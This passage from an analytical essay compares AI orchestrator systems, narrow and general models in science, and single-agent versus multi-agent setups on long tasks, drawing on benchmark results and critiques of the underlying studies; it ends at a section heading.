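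In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) gave their coordinator more to do. It writes a plan of up to five steps, each specifying an instruction, a worker and which earlier answers the worker may see. They trained it by trial and reward (reinforcement learning). The reward was 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong, and 0 if a program couldn't read the plan.

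Su and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but the reward for a correct answer was higher if the answer was cheap, quick and in line with the user's preferences about tools. Their model, Orchestrator-8B, is a further-trained version of Qwen3-8B. It can call other models as well as ordinary tools, for up to 50 turns.

| Coordinator | Parameters | Strongest models it could call | Result against the best single model |
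|---|---|---|---|
| TRINITY | 0.6 billion | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2% against 83.8% on LiveCodeBench (programming problems) |
| Conductor | 7 billion | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.5% against 84.8% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) |
| Orchestrator-8B | 8 billion | GPT-5 | 37.1% against 35.1% on Humanity's Last Exam |

Orchestrator-8B was also cheaper, costing about 9 cents a question, averaged over Humanity's Last Exam and FRAMES, while GPT-5 with the same basic tools cost about 30 cents. The Conductor cost about half as much per question as a design in which all seven workers answered and another call combined their answers.

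Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial successor to the company's two systems. The more powerful version, Fugu-Ultra, directs GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored 73.7 on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, compared with 69.2 for the best of the three. It led by only 50.0 to 49.8 on Humanity's Last Exam and came second to GPT-5.5 on one long-context test. Sakana AI used scores published by the rival models' developers wherever it could, so differences in testing may explain some of the gaps.

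These results show that a coordinator can divide and assign work well with much less knowledge than the workers have, so the premise is too strong as stated. All the coordinators began as broadly trained language models, but TRINITY's job is narrow. A simple classifier could perfectly identify from TRINITY's internal state which of four test collections a question came from, and much of TRINITY's skill may consist of recognising the type of question and choosing the model that suits it.

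The workers make the harder judgements. TRINITY calls a large model to write plans and to check whether answers are right. Fugu-Ultra followed the same pattern while repairing a program that failed when a user added a second login device. Claude Opus 4.8 traced the error through the server's code and reached a dead end. Fugu-Ultra then gave the problem to GPT-5.5 for a fresh look, and GPT-5.5 found the fault in the user's program, not on the server. The coordinator sought the second opinion, but a general worker identified the error in the first diagnosis.

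### What happens without the strongest workers

Su and colleagues' results on Humanity's Last Exam let us compare the value of the workers with the value of the coordinator's training.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Trained 8B coordinator with tools and other models, including GPT-5 | 37.1% |
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1% |
| Untrained 8B coordinator with the same tools and models | 30.6% |
| Trained 8B coordinator with a different set of models, including Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.0% |
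| Claude Opus 4.1 with basic tools | 19.8% |
| Untrained 8B model with basic tools only | 4.7% |

Access to other models raised the untrained coordinator's score by about 26 points, and training added 6.5 more. With a pool of models it hadn't seen in training, the coordinator scored 15 points lower. With either pool, it scored about two points higher than a strong general model from that pool using basic tools. Its lead was larger on FRAMES, where it beat Claude Opus 4.1 by ten points with the new pool.

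The original pool also contained two mathematics models and a coding model, which come closest to narrow specialists. The trained coordinator called these three a total of 0.3 times per problem on average, compared with 4.6 times for the general models, even though its training rewarded it for saving money. This doesn't rule out that better specialists would be useful.

Nielsen and colleagues also tested their coordinator without frontier models, the most capable models of the time. After extra training on random subsets of the workers, it used only open models with around 30 billion parameters and beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%, although Claude had a short output limit and no extended reasoning. This suggests that good coordination can make up for weaker workers. But those workers were still general models, so the result gives little evidence of how well narrow ones would do.

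General ability isn't enough to make a model a good coordinator, because coordination is partly a separate skill, which a small model can learn. When Su and colleagues simply told GPT-5 to coordinate the other models, it scored 21.2%, far below its 35.1% with basic tools alone, because it kept passing work to the weaker GPT-5-mini.

A more capable coordinator seems to help when it has to write the workers' instructions. Nielsen and colleagues trained coordinators with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller one learned to choose the same workers as the larger one, but it gave them worse instructions and got lower scores.

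### A workflow that a person designed

A designer can avoid using a model as coordinator by fixing the steps in advance, as the expert did for the investor calculations. In that case, the designer supplies the general ability before the run begins.

A coordinator can follow fixed steps and still rely on general models to do the work. Sakana AI gave several models the same search procedure for predicting the reading order of characters in classical Japanese letters, whose writers scattered them across the page. In each round, a model wrote programs, and the procedure scored them against an expert's markings on 25 pages and kept the best for the next round. The starting program scored 0.116 on a measure of agreement with the expert. The final score was 0.776 with Fugu-Ultra, 0.642 with the best single model and 0.449 with another. Because the procedure was identical, the differences came from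 the models that wrote the programs.

Fixed designs also suit some tasks better than others. Nielsen and colleagues tested MasRouter, which chooses from a fixed set of human-written roles and collaboration patterns. It averaged 56.9% on four sets of questions, while the best single model averaged 64.1% under the same output limit. They blamed the gap on MasRouter's fixed templates and the difficulty of matching so many models to roles. They were comparing MasRouter with their own system, so they had less reason to tune MasRouter, but their explanation is plausible.

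A workflow can do without general models if every step is as simple as De Prony's additions. In an open-ended task, though, the designer would have to return to revise the steps whenever a result changed what they should be. The designer would then be acting as the system's general coordinator, though only some of the time.

### A market or network without a centre

Tomašev and colleagues think that a patchwork of agents could become generally capable without a central coordinator. Agents would find one another through public listings, borrow or buy skills, and respond to prices, so nobody would need to understand the whole. If many laboratories suspected hydrogen, the price of hydrogen measurements would rise, and developers would build more systems to take those measurements without knowing why anyone wanted them.

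As with Drexler's lookup, though, a buyer has to know what to ask for and judge whether the result is any good. Tomašev and colleagues picture a mature economy of agents in which people mainly orchestrate and verify. In that case, the customers would supply much of the general ability.

A market could need less understanding if somebody offered a prize for an alloy that doesn't crack. Thousands of narrow systems could submit variations, most of them useless, and the prize would go to whichever worked. Evolution produced eyes in roughly this way, without a designer. On a small scale, so did the training of TRINITY's coordinator, where random variation and selection found good settings that nobody had to understand. But this kind of trial and error still needs a reliable way to recognise success, and the researchers who trained TRINITY needed questions with known answers to decide which variations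 to keep.

### When checking is easier than doing

The best reply to the relocation argument is that recognising success often takes far less ability than achieving it. Someone who can't pick a lock can still tell whether a locksmith has opened the door. Managers also direct people who know more than they do, and a hospital director can run a good surgical department without being able to perform surgery.

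Code with tests fits this reply well. A coordinator that doesn't understand the code can still ask for a program, run the tests, and ask again if any fail. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 50 is right is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

How far to trust an accepted program depends on how often a wrong one passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right and f the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If right attempts always pass, the share of accepted attempts that are right is

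p / (p + (1 − p)f)

| Chance that an attempt is right | Chance that a wrong attempt passes | Share of accepted attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 95% |
| 5% | 5% | 51% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |

Making more attempts doesn't change this share. A coordinator can use a rough check on easy work, but it needs a stricter one on problems its workers are weaker at, and an excellent one on problems they almost never solve.

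Good tests can be strict, but writing them requires an understanding of what the program is for. In one of Sakana AI's examples, GPT-5.5 set up a server for software packages and confirmed that it responded. Claude Opus 4.8 then found that the response had come from a leftover server process. A coordinator that only checked whether the server responded would have accepted the work.

Checking code is also much harder without tests. When all seven workers answered and another model combined their answers, the system scored 38.6% on LiveCodeBench, while GPT-5 alone scored 57.5%. Nielsen and colleagues found from the logs that wrong solutions often misled the final model. That model received GPT-5's answer along with the others but couldn't reliably identify which was right.

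A narrow coordinator would have much more difficulty choosing a research question. One narrow program could check whether anybody has already published an answer, and another could estimate the cost of the experiments, but neither could tell whether the question is worth asking. That depends on what else the answer would change, possibly across several fields, and the evidence may take ten years to arrive. Even then, nobody sees what would have happened if the laboratory had chosen a different question. Recognising a good question probably takes similar knowledge to thinking of one.

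The same difficulty affects the training of a coordinator. Nielsen and colleagues trained theirs on 51,200 scored plans (200 rounds of 256), all for problems with known answers. No laboratory could score that many research programmes. Developers might train on a quick substitute, such as citations or reviewers' opinions, but the coordinator would then learn to choose questions that score well on that measure.

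Research becomes easier to coordinate once somebody has chosen the question and the measure of success. Sakana AI tested Fugu-Ultra on AutoResearch, where a person has already chosen both. The agent repeatedly edits the training program of a small language model and keeps any change that improves the model's predictions. Each system ran 123 experiments in about 14 hours. Fugu-Ultra's average error was 0.9774, and the best single model's was 0.9781. That lead could easily be luck, because each system had only three runs and the results varied between runs by more than the difference between the two averages.

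The comparison with managers has another weakness. Managers can know less than their staff partly because the staff correct their mistakes. A surgeon, for example, can tell the hospital director that a plan is dangerous or that the director has misunderstood the problem. The large models likewise correct TRINITY's mistakes, but narrow specialists would carry out a mistaken assignment without detecting the error.

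### How to audit a system of specialists

The premise therefore needs a small correction. The coordinator needn't be general if the workers, the designer or the customers supply the missing judgement. Anyone who claims that a system has no general component should be able to show this by removing or weakening its parts:

1. List everything that contributes judgement, including people, answer keys and models used only in training. Su and colleagues, for example, used GPT-5 to judge answers while they trained their coordinator, and another language model wrote the descriptions of the available models.
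2. Measure the best single component with the same tools and budget. If it does as well as the whole system, the other components add nothing on that task.
3. Remove each component in turn, or replace it with a weaker one. Then remove all the general models together. If Fugu-Ultra lost GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 might take over its work, so separate removals could make each model look dispensable even if losing both would be fatal.
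4. Retrain the coordinator after each removal. Otherwise a fall in the score may only mean that it doesn't yet know how to use the remaining workers.
5. Replace the coordinator with random choices, then with a simple rule, and then with a stronger general model. This shows how much its decisions matter and whether more general ability would improve them.
6. Repeat the test on tasks that the designers haven't seen, including some where an early result makes the original plan useless. Nobody may change the workflow or the instructions during the run.

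Removing a component or human help is fatal if the system can no longer do the task at a useful level, even after retraining and with a larger budget. If only removing the general workers is fatal, the system is a team of general models with a small dispatcher. If the system fails only when people stop adjusting the workflow, those people were the coordinator. The claim passes if the system still works on the unfamiliar tasks without any general models or human help.

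## Whether broad training beats narrow training in science

A system of narrow specialists can pass this audit only if each specialist is good enough at its own job. The premise about breadth is that a specialist usually won't be, because it lacks abilities that come from broad training. But training on one task can also make a model worse at another, which researchers call *interference*. A general model beats a specialist at the specialist's own job only if transfer from other subjects outweighs the interference.

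### A theorem in favour of specialists

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a single model must lose to a set of specialists. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, θ, and that task k has a best setting, θ_k. A specialist can use the best setting for its task, but a model that does every task has to use a compromise, θ_mono. Its average loss is then higher than the specialists' by about

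Σ (α_k / 2) H_k (θ_mono − θ_k)²

The sum runs over the tasks, α_k is task k's share of the work, and H_k measures how quickly the loss on that task grows as θ moves away from its best setting. Take two equally common tasks with best settings of 0 and 4, and let H be 1 for both. The compromise is θ = 2, and the loss on each task is 2 higher than a specialist's. If H is 3 for the first task, the compromise moves to θ = 1. The extra loss falls to 1.5 on the first task but rises to 4.5 on the second. Liao and colleagues call this "the Average Trap", and the same reasoning applies to models with billions of adjustable numbers.

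Their second result concerns the amount of training data. A model needs far more examples when its inputs can vary in more independent ways, or *dimensions*. Ignoring constants, a single model that covers D dimensions needs about ε^(−D) examples to reduce its error to ε. If K specialists each cover at most d dimensions, they need about (K/ε)^d examples in total. With D = 20, d = 5, K = 4 and a target error of 0.1, the single model needs 10^20 examples and the specialists need about 100 million.

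These figures depend on tasks that separate cleanly and on a router that almost always picks the right specialist. Liao and colleagues also consider cases where these conditions hold only partly. If the tasks share a fraction γ of their structure, the penalty shrinks to 1 − γ of its original size, so if they share nine tenths, a tenth of the penalty remains. Adding specialists also makes routing harder, and beyond some number the harm from routing mistakes outweighs the gain from extra specialisation.

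### One network can hold many specialists

The first result is correct for a model with too little capacity to do every task well. But a large enough network could contain all the specialists and the router as separate parts. One setting of θ would then be best for every task, and the penalty would be zero. Liao and colleagues assume in their second result that the model has enough capacity to fit all its training data. The Average Trap therefore limits models that lack capacity or whose training fails to find that setting of θ. Experiments are needed to measure how large this problem is in practice.

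The second result has a more serious flaw. Liao and colleagues define real-world data as lying on a collection of low-dimensional surfaces, but the bound they apply to the single model is for data that fill the whole high-dimensional space. Kpotufe's *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2011) shows that even for a very simple learner, which predicts by averaging the most similar known examples, the error depends on the dimension of the surface near the new case, not that of the surrounding space. One model can therefore get much the same benefit without anyone dividing the data among specialists.

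Routing is also difficult in practice. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (Marjanović, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested pools of up to 23 models on hard science questions. A perfect router would have gained a lot from the larger pools, because some model in the pool often had the right answer. The real router learned which model to choose by using 15,500 practice questions, but it seldom beat the best single model in its pool. Voting and a judging model did no better overall, and adding models nearly always made the results worse. Only pools of models from one developer's family improved fairly often.

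This router was simple, and most of its models were general ones with overlapping strengths, so it could gain little by choosing among them. TRINITY and the Conductor chose among strong general models more successfully, though their lead over the best single model was small. The theorem requires specialists with clearly different strengths and a way to tell which one suits a new question. The second condition is hard to meet on an open-ended problem, since nobody knows at the start which field the answer will come from.

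### When it pays to pool data

Liao and colleagues say explicitly that they assume abundant data. A small calculation shows how much depends on this.

Suppose the average strengths of two related alloys differ by d, and a laboratory has n measurements of each, with random errors of variance s². If the laboratory estimates each strength separately, the average squared error is s²/n. If it pools all the measurements and uses their mean for both alloys, the random error halves to s²/2n, but each estimate is now off by d/2. The average squared error is then

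s²/2n + d²/4

Pooling is better when this is less than s²/n, which means when

d² < 2s²/n

The laboratory can also compromise by moving each alloy's own average part of the way towards the other's. The best fraction to move is (s²/n) / (2s²/n + d²). The table gives the average squared errors for s = 10 and d = 2.

| Measurements of each alloy | Separate estimates | Pooled estimate | Best blend |
|---|---|---|---|
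| 5 | 20 | 11 | 10.9 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 500 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.19 |

Data about the wrong alloy are very useful when the laboratory has five measurements, but are mostly a source of bias when it has 500. The blend does best throughout, although the laboratory would have to estimate d to use it. Fine-tuning a broadly trained model on a narrow subject is similar to the blend, because the new data determine how far the model moves from what it learned in broad training.

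Open-ended problems usually come with few data, which favours broad training. If an alloy cracks unexpectedly, for example, there won't be 500 similar cases to learn from. But such an alloy is likely to be unusual, so d may be large, and a model that relies on data from ordinary alloys could be badly wrong about it. Broad training helps most when a new problem resembles something else the model has learned about, even if the resemblance isn't obvious.

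### General and specialised models on the same questions

In the largest recent comparison, general models scored higher on average than science-specialised ones. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Experts wrote the questions from published papers and their own lab work, and nearly all the questions depend on experimental evidence such as a spectrum, a gel or a microscope image. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, and the four specialised models averaged 25.0%. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best specialised model scored 29.0%.

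Han and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training and settings. The general models include the most expensive commercial systems. The four specialised models all come from one series, Intern-S, and cover many sciences, so they are narrow only compared with the general models. Differences in resources could explain the whole 12-point gap.

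The errors also show a drawback of breadth. In a typical model, about a fifth of the classified mistakes were what Han and colleagues call "prior knowledge override", in which the model gave a familiar explanation that conflicted with the image. This is like the bias in the pooled estimate, where ordinary cases pull the answer for an unusual case towards their own. The models were also less accurate on questions that spanned several disciplines (32.0%) than on questions within one (38.6%). Those averages cover all 28 models, so we can't tell from them whether the specialised models' accuracy fell more.

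Marjanović and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using models built from the same base. They tested Meta's general Llama-3.1-8B model against a physics model and a chemistry model, both made by other teams. The general model did better in every science subject, and its lead was especially clear in physics and chemistry. Each specialised model answered some questions that the general model missed, but these were spread fairly evenly across subjects, and even the chemistry model's were not mostly in chemistry.

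A second comparison used models with different origins but similar overall performance. The specialists again had no consistent advantage in their own fields.

These results show that a model's speciality is a poor guide to where it will do well. They are weaker evidence about what specialised training could achieve. All the models in the first comparison were small, and Meta presumably spent far more on refining its general version than the other teams spent on theirs. The physics model's developer built it mainly to assist cosmologists, not to solve general physics problems.

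### Programming and mathematics olympiads

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a specialised OpenAI system with the company's general models. The specialised system, o1-ioi, was the general reasoning model o1 with extra training in programming and a procedure that engineers designed for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. Using this procedure, it wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped similar ones and chose up to 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal. A later general model, o3, scored 396 with the normal limit of 50 submissions and without the hand-designed procedure.

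Results from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, show the order of events more clearly:

| System | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|
| o1, general | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, with extra training in programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, with the hand-designed procedure as well | 2214 |
| o3, general | 2724 |

Specialisation clearly improved o1. The next general model, o3, then outperformed the specialised o1, as we would expect from Shah's argument about end-to-end training. But o3 was also trained with much more reinforcement learning, including practice on code, so its lead doesn't show how much breadth helped. OpenAI could presumably have specialised o3 as well.

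Mathematics also moved from specialised systems towards general models. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people had to translate the problems into Lean first, and the slowest solution took three days. In 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each scored 35 points, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the time limit for human contestants.

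The problems were different each year, and Google had given its Gemini model extra training on mathematical proofs. Specialised provers were still improving too. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. The general models' main advantage was probably that they didn't need the problems translated into a formal language. This matters for research because an unfamiliar problem may not have been translated already.

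AlphaProof also depended on a general model. To give it enough practice, Google DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate a large collection of mathematics problems from ordinary language into Lean.

### Where narrow models win

Narrow models do much better when the answer has a fixed form, such as one number or a list of coordinates. *S1-Omni* (2026) describes a model of intermediate breadth, trained on about 200 tasks from several sciences. It can predict a property of a molecule or crystal by passing a written description through a large shared network and then a separate output component. Its developers, ScienceOne AI and Wenge AI, compared it on 48 properties with two general models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with narrower models built for molecules or materials. *S1-Omni* beat the better general model on 40 properties but beat the best narrower model on only 8.

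| Property | Better general model | S1-Omni | Best narrower model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy gap of a molecule (error, lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.022 | 0.0035 |
| Solubility in water (error, lower is better) | 19.4 | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Blocking of a heart channel by a drug (score, higher is better) | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Stability of a crystal (score, higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

Some of the general models' errors are too large to be a fair measure of their scientific ability. The solubility values span only about 13 units, so an average error of 19.4 suggests that the model often answered in the wrong units or format. A better prompt might have prevented much of this error. The narrower models' lead over S1-Omni is more convincing, because S1-Omni had learned to produce answers in the right form.

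The exceptions fit the pooling calculation fairly well. Six of S1-Omni's eight wins came on collections of roughly 2,000 molecules or fewer, and it lost on all seven properties from QM9, which has about 130,000. But it also lost on most of the other small collections, so scarce data alone were not enough for it to win.

To measure interference between properties, the developers also gave each of 12 properties its own output component in place of a shared one, leaving the rest of the model the same. The average error on the chemical properties with numerical answers fell from 0.88 to 0.83, and the score on the material properties rose from 1.56 to 2.03. The change made almost no difference when the model only had to sort molecules into classes. So for numerical answers, it worked best to process the input in a shared part of the model and give each property its own output component.

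In one test on unusual molecules, using a molecule's three-dimensional shape helped more than training on other subjects. The developers compared S1-Omni, the broader model, with GotenNet, a narrow model that uses this shape, on eight molecular properties, holding back the molecules with the most extreme values for testing. GotenNet made smaller errors on five properties. S1-Omni reportedly made smaller errors on the other three, but a second measure contradicts this. On those three, S1-Omni's predictions for the extreme molecules had a negative R², meaning they fitted worse than a constant guess would have, while GotenNet's R² was slightly positive. A model with much smaller errors on the same molecules should have a higher R², so the two sets of errors may be in different units. S1-Omni also tended to pull extreme values towards the middle of the range in its training data.

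The best-known success of a narrow system is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Google DeepMind trained the second version on about 170,000 known structures. In a blind test in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with laboratory methods. Biologists had spent decades collecting the structures, each prediction was a set of coordinates, and the test's organisers could score it against a measured structure.

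Some breadth helped even AlphaFold. It learned from very different kinds of protein together, so it could apply what it learned from one family to another. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also covers DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Abramson and colleagues (2024) found in *Accurate Structure Prediction of Biomolecular Interactions with AlphaFold 3* that it beat several tools built for only one kind of molecular interaction. AlphaFold 3 is still far too narrow to plan an experiment, but its results are a reason to doubt that the narrowest possible specialist is usually best.

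### More specific hypotheses

A test of research hypotheses complicates the pattern that the evidence so far might suggest, in which specialists are good at prediction and general models at ideas. For *Matter to Mechanism*, Sourav, He and colleagues (2026) extracted 2,645 problems from papers on materials, many of them about batteries. One paper concerns a battery electrode that loses capacity partly because lithium ions move through it too slowly. Each system had to propose a remedy and explain why it would work. The test compared ChemDFM-8B, a chemistry model with 8 billion parameters, with five general systems, three of which were versions of Gemini with different prompts or access to retrieved documents.

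Automatic measures scored each answer from 0 to 1. The researchers scored the solutions from the original papers in the same way.

| Measure | Published solutions | ChemDFM-8B | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| How specific the mechanism is | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| How well it addresses the problem | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16–0.19 |
| Coherence of the reasoning | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.72–0.75 |
| Plausibility of the remedy | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

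The chemistry model described mechanisms about four times as specifically as the general systems, even though it was probably far smaller than Gemini. Its answers were also less coherent and less plausible. Sourav and colleagues classified 27% of them as "novel but implausible", and none of the general systems' answers. The specialist seems to have learned a lot of chemical detail, but to be worse at judging which details were credible in a given case.

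The measures are doubtful. The published solutions scored lowest on how well they addressed the problems, even though they came from researchers working on those exact problems. Two versions of Gemini, asked to judge pairs of answers, agreed only 32% of the time. One strongly preferred ChemDFM-8B to Gemini with the stronger prompt, while the other called 36 of the 50 comparisons a tie. Nobody tested the proposed remedies in a laboratory.

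If the result is right, a laboratory could sensibly use the specialist to propose mechanisms and another system to criticise them. The critic would have to recognise implausible mechanisms in many different problems. The general systems were better at producing plausible mechanisms in this test, so the laboratory would have good reason to choose a general model as the critic.

### Specialists made from general models

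*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for specialisation. LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long doubted that language models will reach human-level intelligence. The paper argues that human intelligence isn't truly general either, and that people seem general because they judge themselves by the tasks they can do and care about. It concludes that a system with limited resources should become excellent at the tasks that matter instead of spending some of those resources on everything else, since a system that predicts protein structures, for example, gains little from being able to fold laundry.

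This argument is persuasive about the finished system, but the paper's goal is an intelligence that can *learn* to exceed people at any important task, including tasks people can't do at all. Such a learner would be general in the sense that matters for open-ended science, since it could acquire whatever skill a new problem required. The argument therefore supports producing specialists on demand more than a fixed collection of them. It also leaves open how the learner becomes so adaptable, and broad training is one of the most promising answers.

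In *Updating Drexler's CAIS Model* (2023), Matthew Barnett noted that Drexler's services model had pictured developers building each service separately. Since then, developers have usually trained one large general model and then adapted it to particular jobs, much as people get a general education before they learn a profession. Barnett thought that many specialised services could still do most of the work, but that they would be adapted from the same kind of general model.

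The specialists in the science comparisons mostly fit his description. The physics and chemistry models that Marjanović and colleagues tested began as Llama, and o1-ioi began as o1. AlphaFold is the main exception, because its developers trained it directly on proteins.

A model adapted from a general one may count as narrow if it has lost enough of its other abilities. A team of such models could then work without any general component, but someone would first have to build the general model they were adapted from. A policy of building only narrow AI would prevent that step and leave developers with specialists like AlphaFold, which need a large collection of examples for each new job.

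### What the winning specialists have in common

Narrow models most clearly outperform general ones when the answer has a fixed form and many examples with known answers are available. Both conditions seem to matter. Predicting a protein's structure or a molecule's energy gap meets both, and developers can also build useful knowledge into these models, such as how atoms fit together in three dimensions. General models have done better on questions that mix images with text, describe an unfamiliar experiment or leave the form of the answer open. A specialist model can also lead on a task such as competitive programming until a better general model arrives.

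Nearly all the comparisons behind this pattern mix breadth with size, budget or date, which limits how well they support it. A clean test would train two models of the same size from scratch with the same amount of computation, one only on materials science and the other partly on unrelated subjects. Researchers would then give both models new problems in materials science, some with a fixed form of answer and some without. They would also have to vary the amount of data, because the pooling calculation suggests that a different model could come out ahead as the data increase. None of the comparisons of general and specialised models comes close to this.

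If the pattern holds, most research projects need both kinds of model. A narrow model would be a good choice for identifying the cracked alloy's crystal structure from an X-ray pattern, since that job has a standard output and many known examples. Deciding whether the structure explains the crack would take a general model, because the answer may depend on how the part was welded or what the factory used to clean it, and no collection of crystal structures contains that information.

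## One agent against teams on long agentic work

Even when a project needs a general model, developers can assign the work to one agent or divide it among several. Recent experiments compare the two approaches on tasks that take many steps, such as web research, financial analysis and programming.

### Where teams gain and where they lose

For *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of such tasks. Each model worked in five arrangements, with the same tools and instructions:

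- A single agent did everything.
- In an *independent* team, several agents worked alone, and their answers were simply joined together without any comparison.
- In a *centralised* team, a coordinator assigned the parts and checked the results over several rounds.
- In a *decentralised* team, the agents debated until they reached a consensus.
- A *hybrid* team had a coordinator, but the workers could also message one another.

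One model was no longer available for the last two task sets, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set. The table gives average success rates.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Finding facts on the web | 32% | 32% | 21% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 62% | 56% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
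| Command-line tasks | 34% | 28% | 35% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 17% |

Compared with the single agent, the centralised team did 81% better on financial analysis, and the independent team did 70% worse on crafting. The average difference across all tasks and team types was close to zero.

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In the financial task, one agent could study news and regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to work through these sources in turn and didn't get far into any of them. Crafting a diorite wall in Minecraft takes only three steps: looking up the recipe, placing six blocks and crafting. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although every agent could already see the inventory. This is good evidence that splitting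 a task needlessly does harm, but weaker evidence against having a team available, because a coordinator free to leave the whole job with one agent could have avoided most of the loss.

The tasks were also short, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt and about seven turns for a single agent. The claim of equal budgets is doubtful. Across four of the six task sets combined, single agents and centralised teams succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the single agents reportedly achieved about three times as many successes per token. These results can't both be right if the two systems used the same number of tokens. The researchers also describe matching the maximum number of rounds, so the systems may have had equal limits but used different amounts of computation.

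Unequal budgets also complicated a public disagreement between two AI companies in June 2025. In "How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System", Anthropic described a team in which Claude Opus 4 directed several copies of a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, that searched the web in parallel. On the company's own research questions, the team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But Anthropic reported that a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. The team's advantage may therefore have come largely from using nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic acknowledged this and recommended teams only for valuable tasks that divide easily. It thought most programming was a poor fit.

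Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, took the opposite side in "Don't Build Multi-Agents". In his example, agents build a copy of the mobile game Flappy Bird. One makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., another makes a bird in a different style, and a third must combine them. Every action involves small decisions that nobody writes down, so agents that can't see one another's work will make conflicting decisions. Yan recommended a single agent with one continuous context, which it could compress on long jobs.

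The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest, because searching many sources resembles the financial task, while building a game is closer to the crafting task. In 2026 Yan softened his advice, saying that extra agents could help by contributing ideas or reviews as long as one agent did all the writing.

### How well a formula predicts the better arrangement

The researchers who made the 260 comparisons also fitted a formula with 20 adjustable numbers to predict success rates. It adds up weighted measurements, including the model's score on general tests, the number of tools, the number of agents, how often a single agent succeeds, and measures of coordination such as how many messages the agents send. Nine of the terms multiply two measurements together, so the effect of one can depend on the other. For example, extra agents may help less when a single agent already does well.

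The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared errors from always guessing the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect formula and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average. A formula with many adjustable numbers can fit its own data well by accident, so the researchers fitted theirs to four fifths of the results and predicted the remaining fifth, repeating this for each fifth. The average R² was 0.373, which is modest. A much simpler formula that used only the model's score, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the other terms added almost nothing. The measures of coordination could add little information beyond identifying the arrangement, because each had one fixed value per arrangement, which the researchers used for every task.

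The formula did better at ranking the arrangements. It identified the best one in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those cases came from the same six task sets. When the researchers left out a whole task set, the formula predicted its success rates poorly.

The best-known result from the formula is that extra agents start to do harm once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. In the formula, the effect of extra agents is proportional to

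0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's success rate)

where the success rate is in standard deviations from its average. This is zero at 0.17, which corresponds to about 45%. The idea is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement. The number itself is much less certain. The 95% interval for the first term runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second term is also less secure than it looks, because the 260 results come from only six task sets and are not independent. After correcting for problems of this kind, the researchers describe this term as suggestive.

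The success rates include exceptions to the threshold in both directions. Decentralised teams raised the score on office tasks from 63% to 66%, although the single agent already scored well above the threshold. On web research and command-line tasks, the single agent scored below it, but a coordinator brought no real benefit. A low single-agent score is therefore at best a reason to try a team.

Another prominent result is that independent teams "amplified" errors 17.2 times, and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate how much extra work came from coordination failures during a run, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. On the four task sets with combined results, independent teams failed 63% of the time and single agents 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Central checking seemed to help, since centralised teams failed only slightly more often than single agents. The independent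 teams had no way to compare their answers, not even a vote, so their poor results are not evidence against repeated attempts with a sensible way to choose among them.

### Why capable agents work together badly

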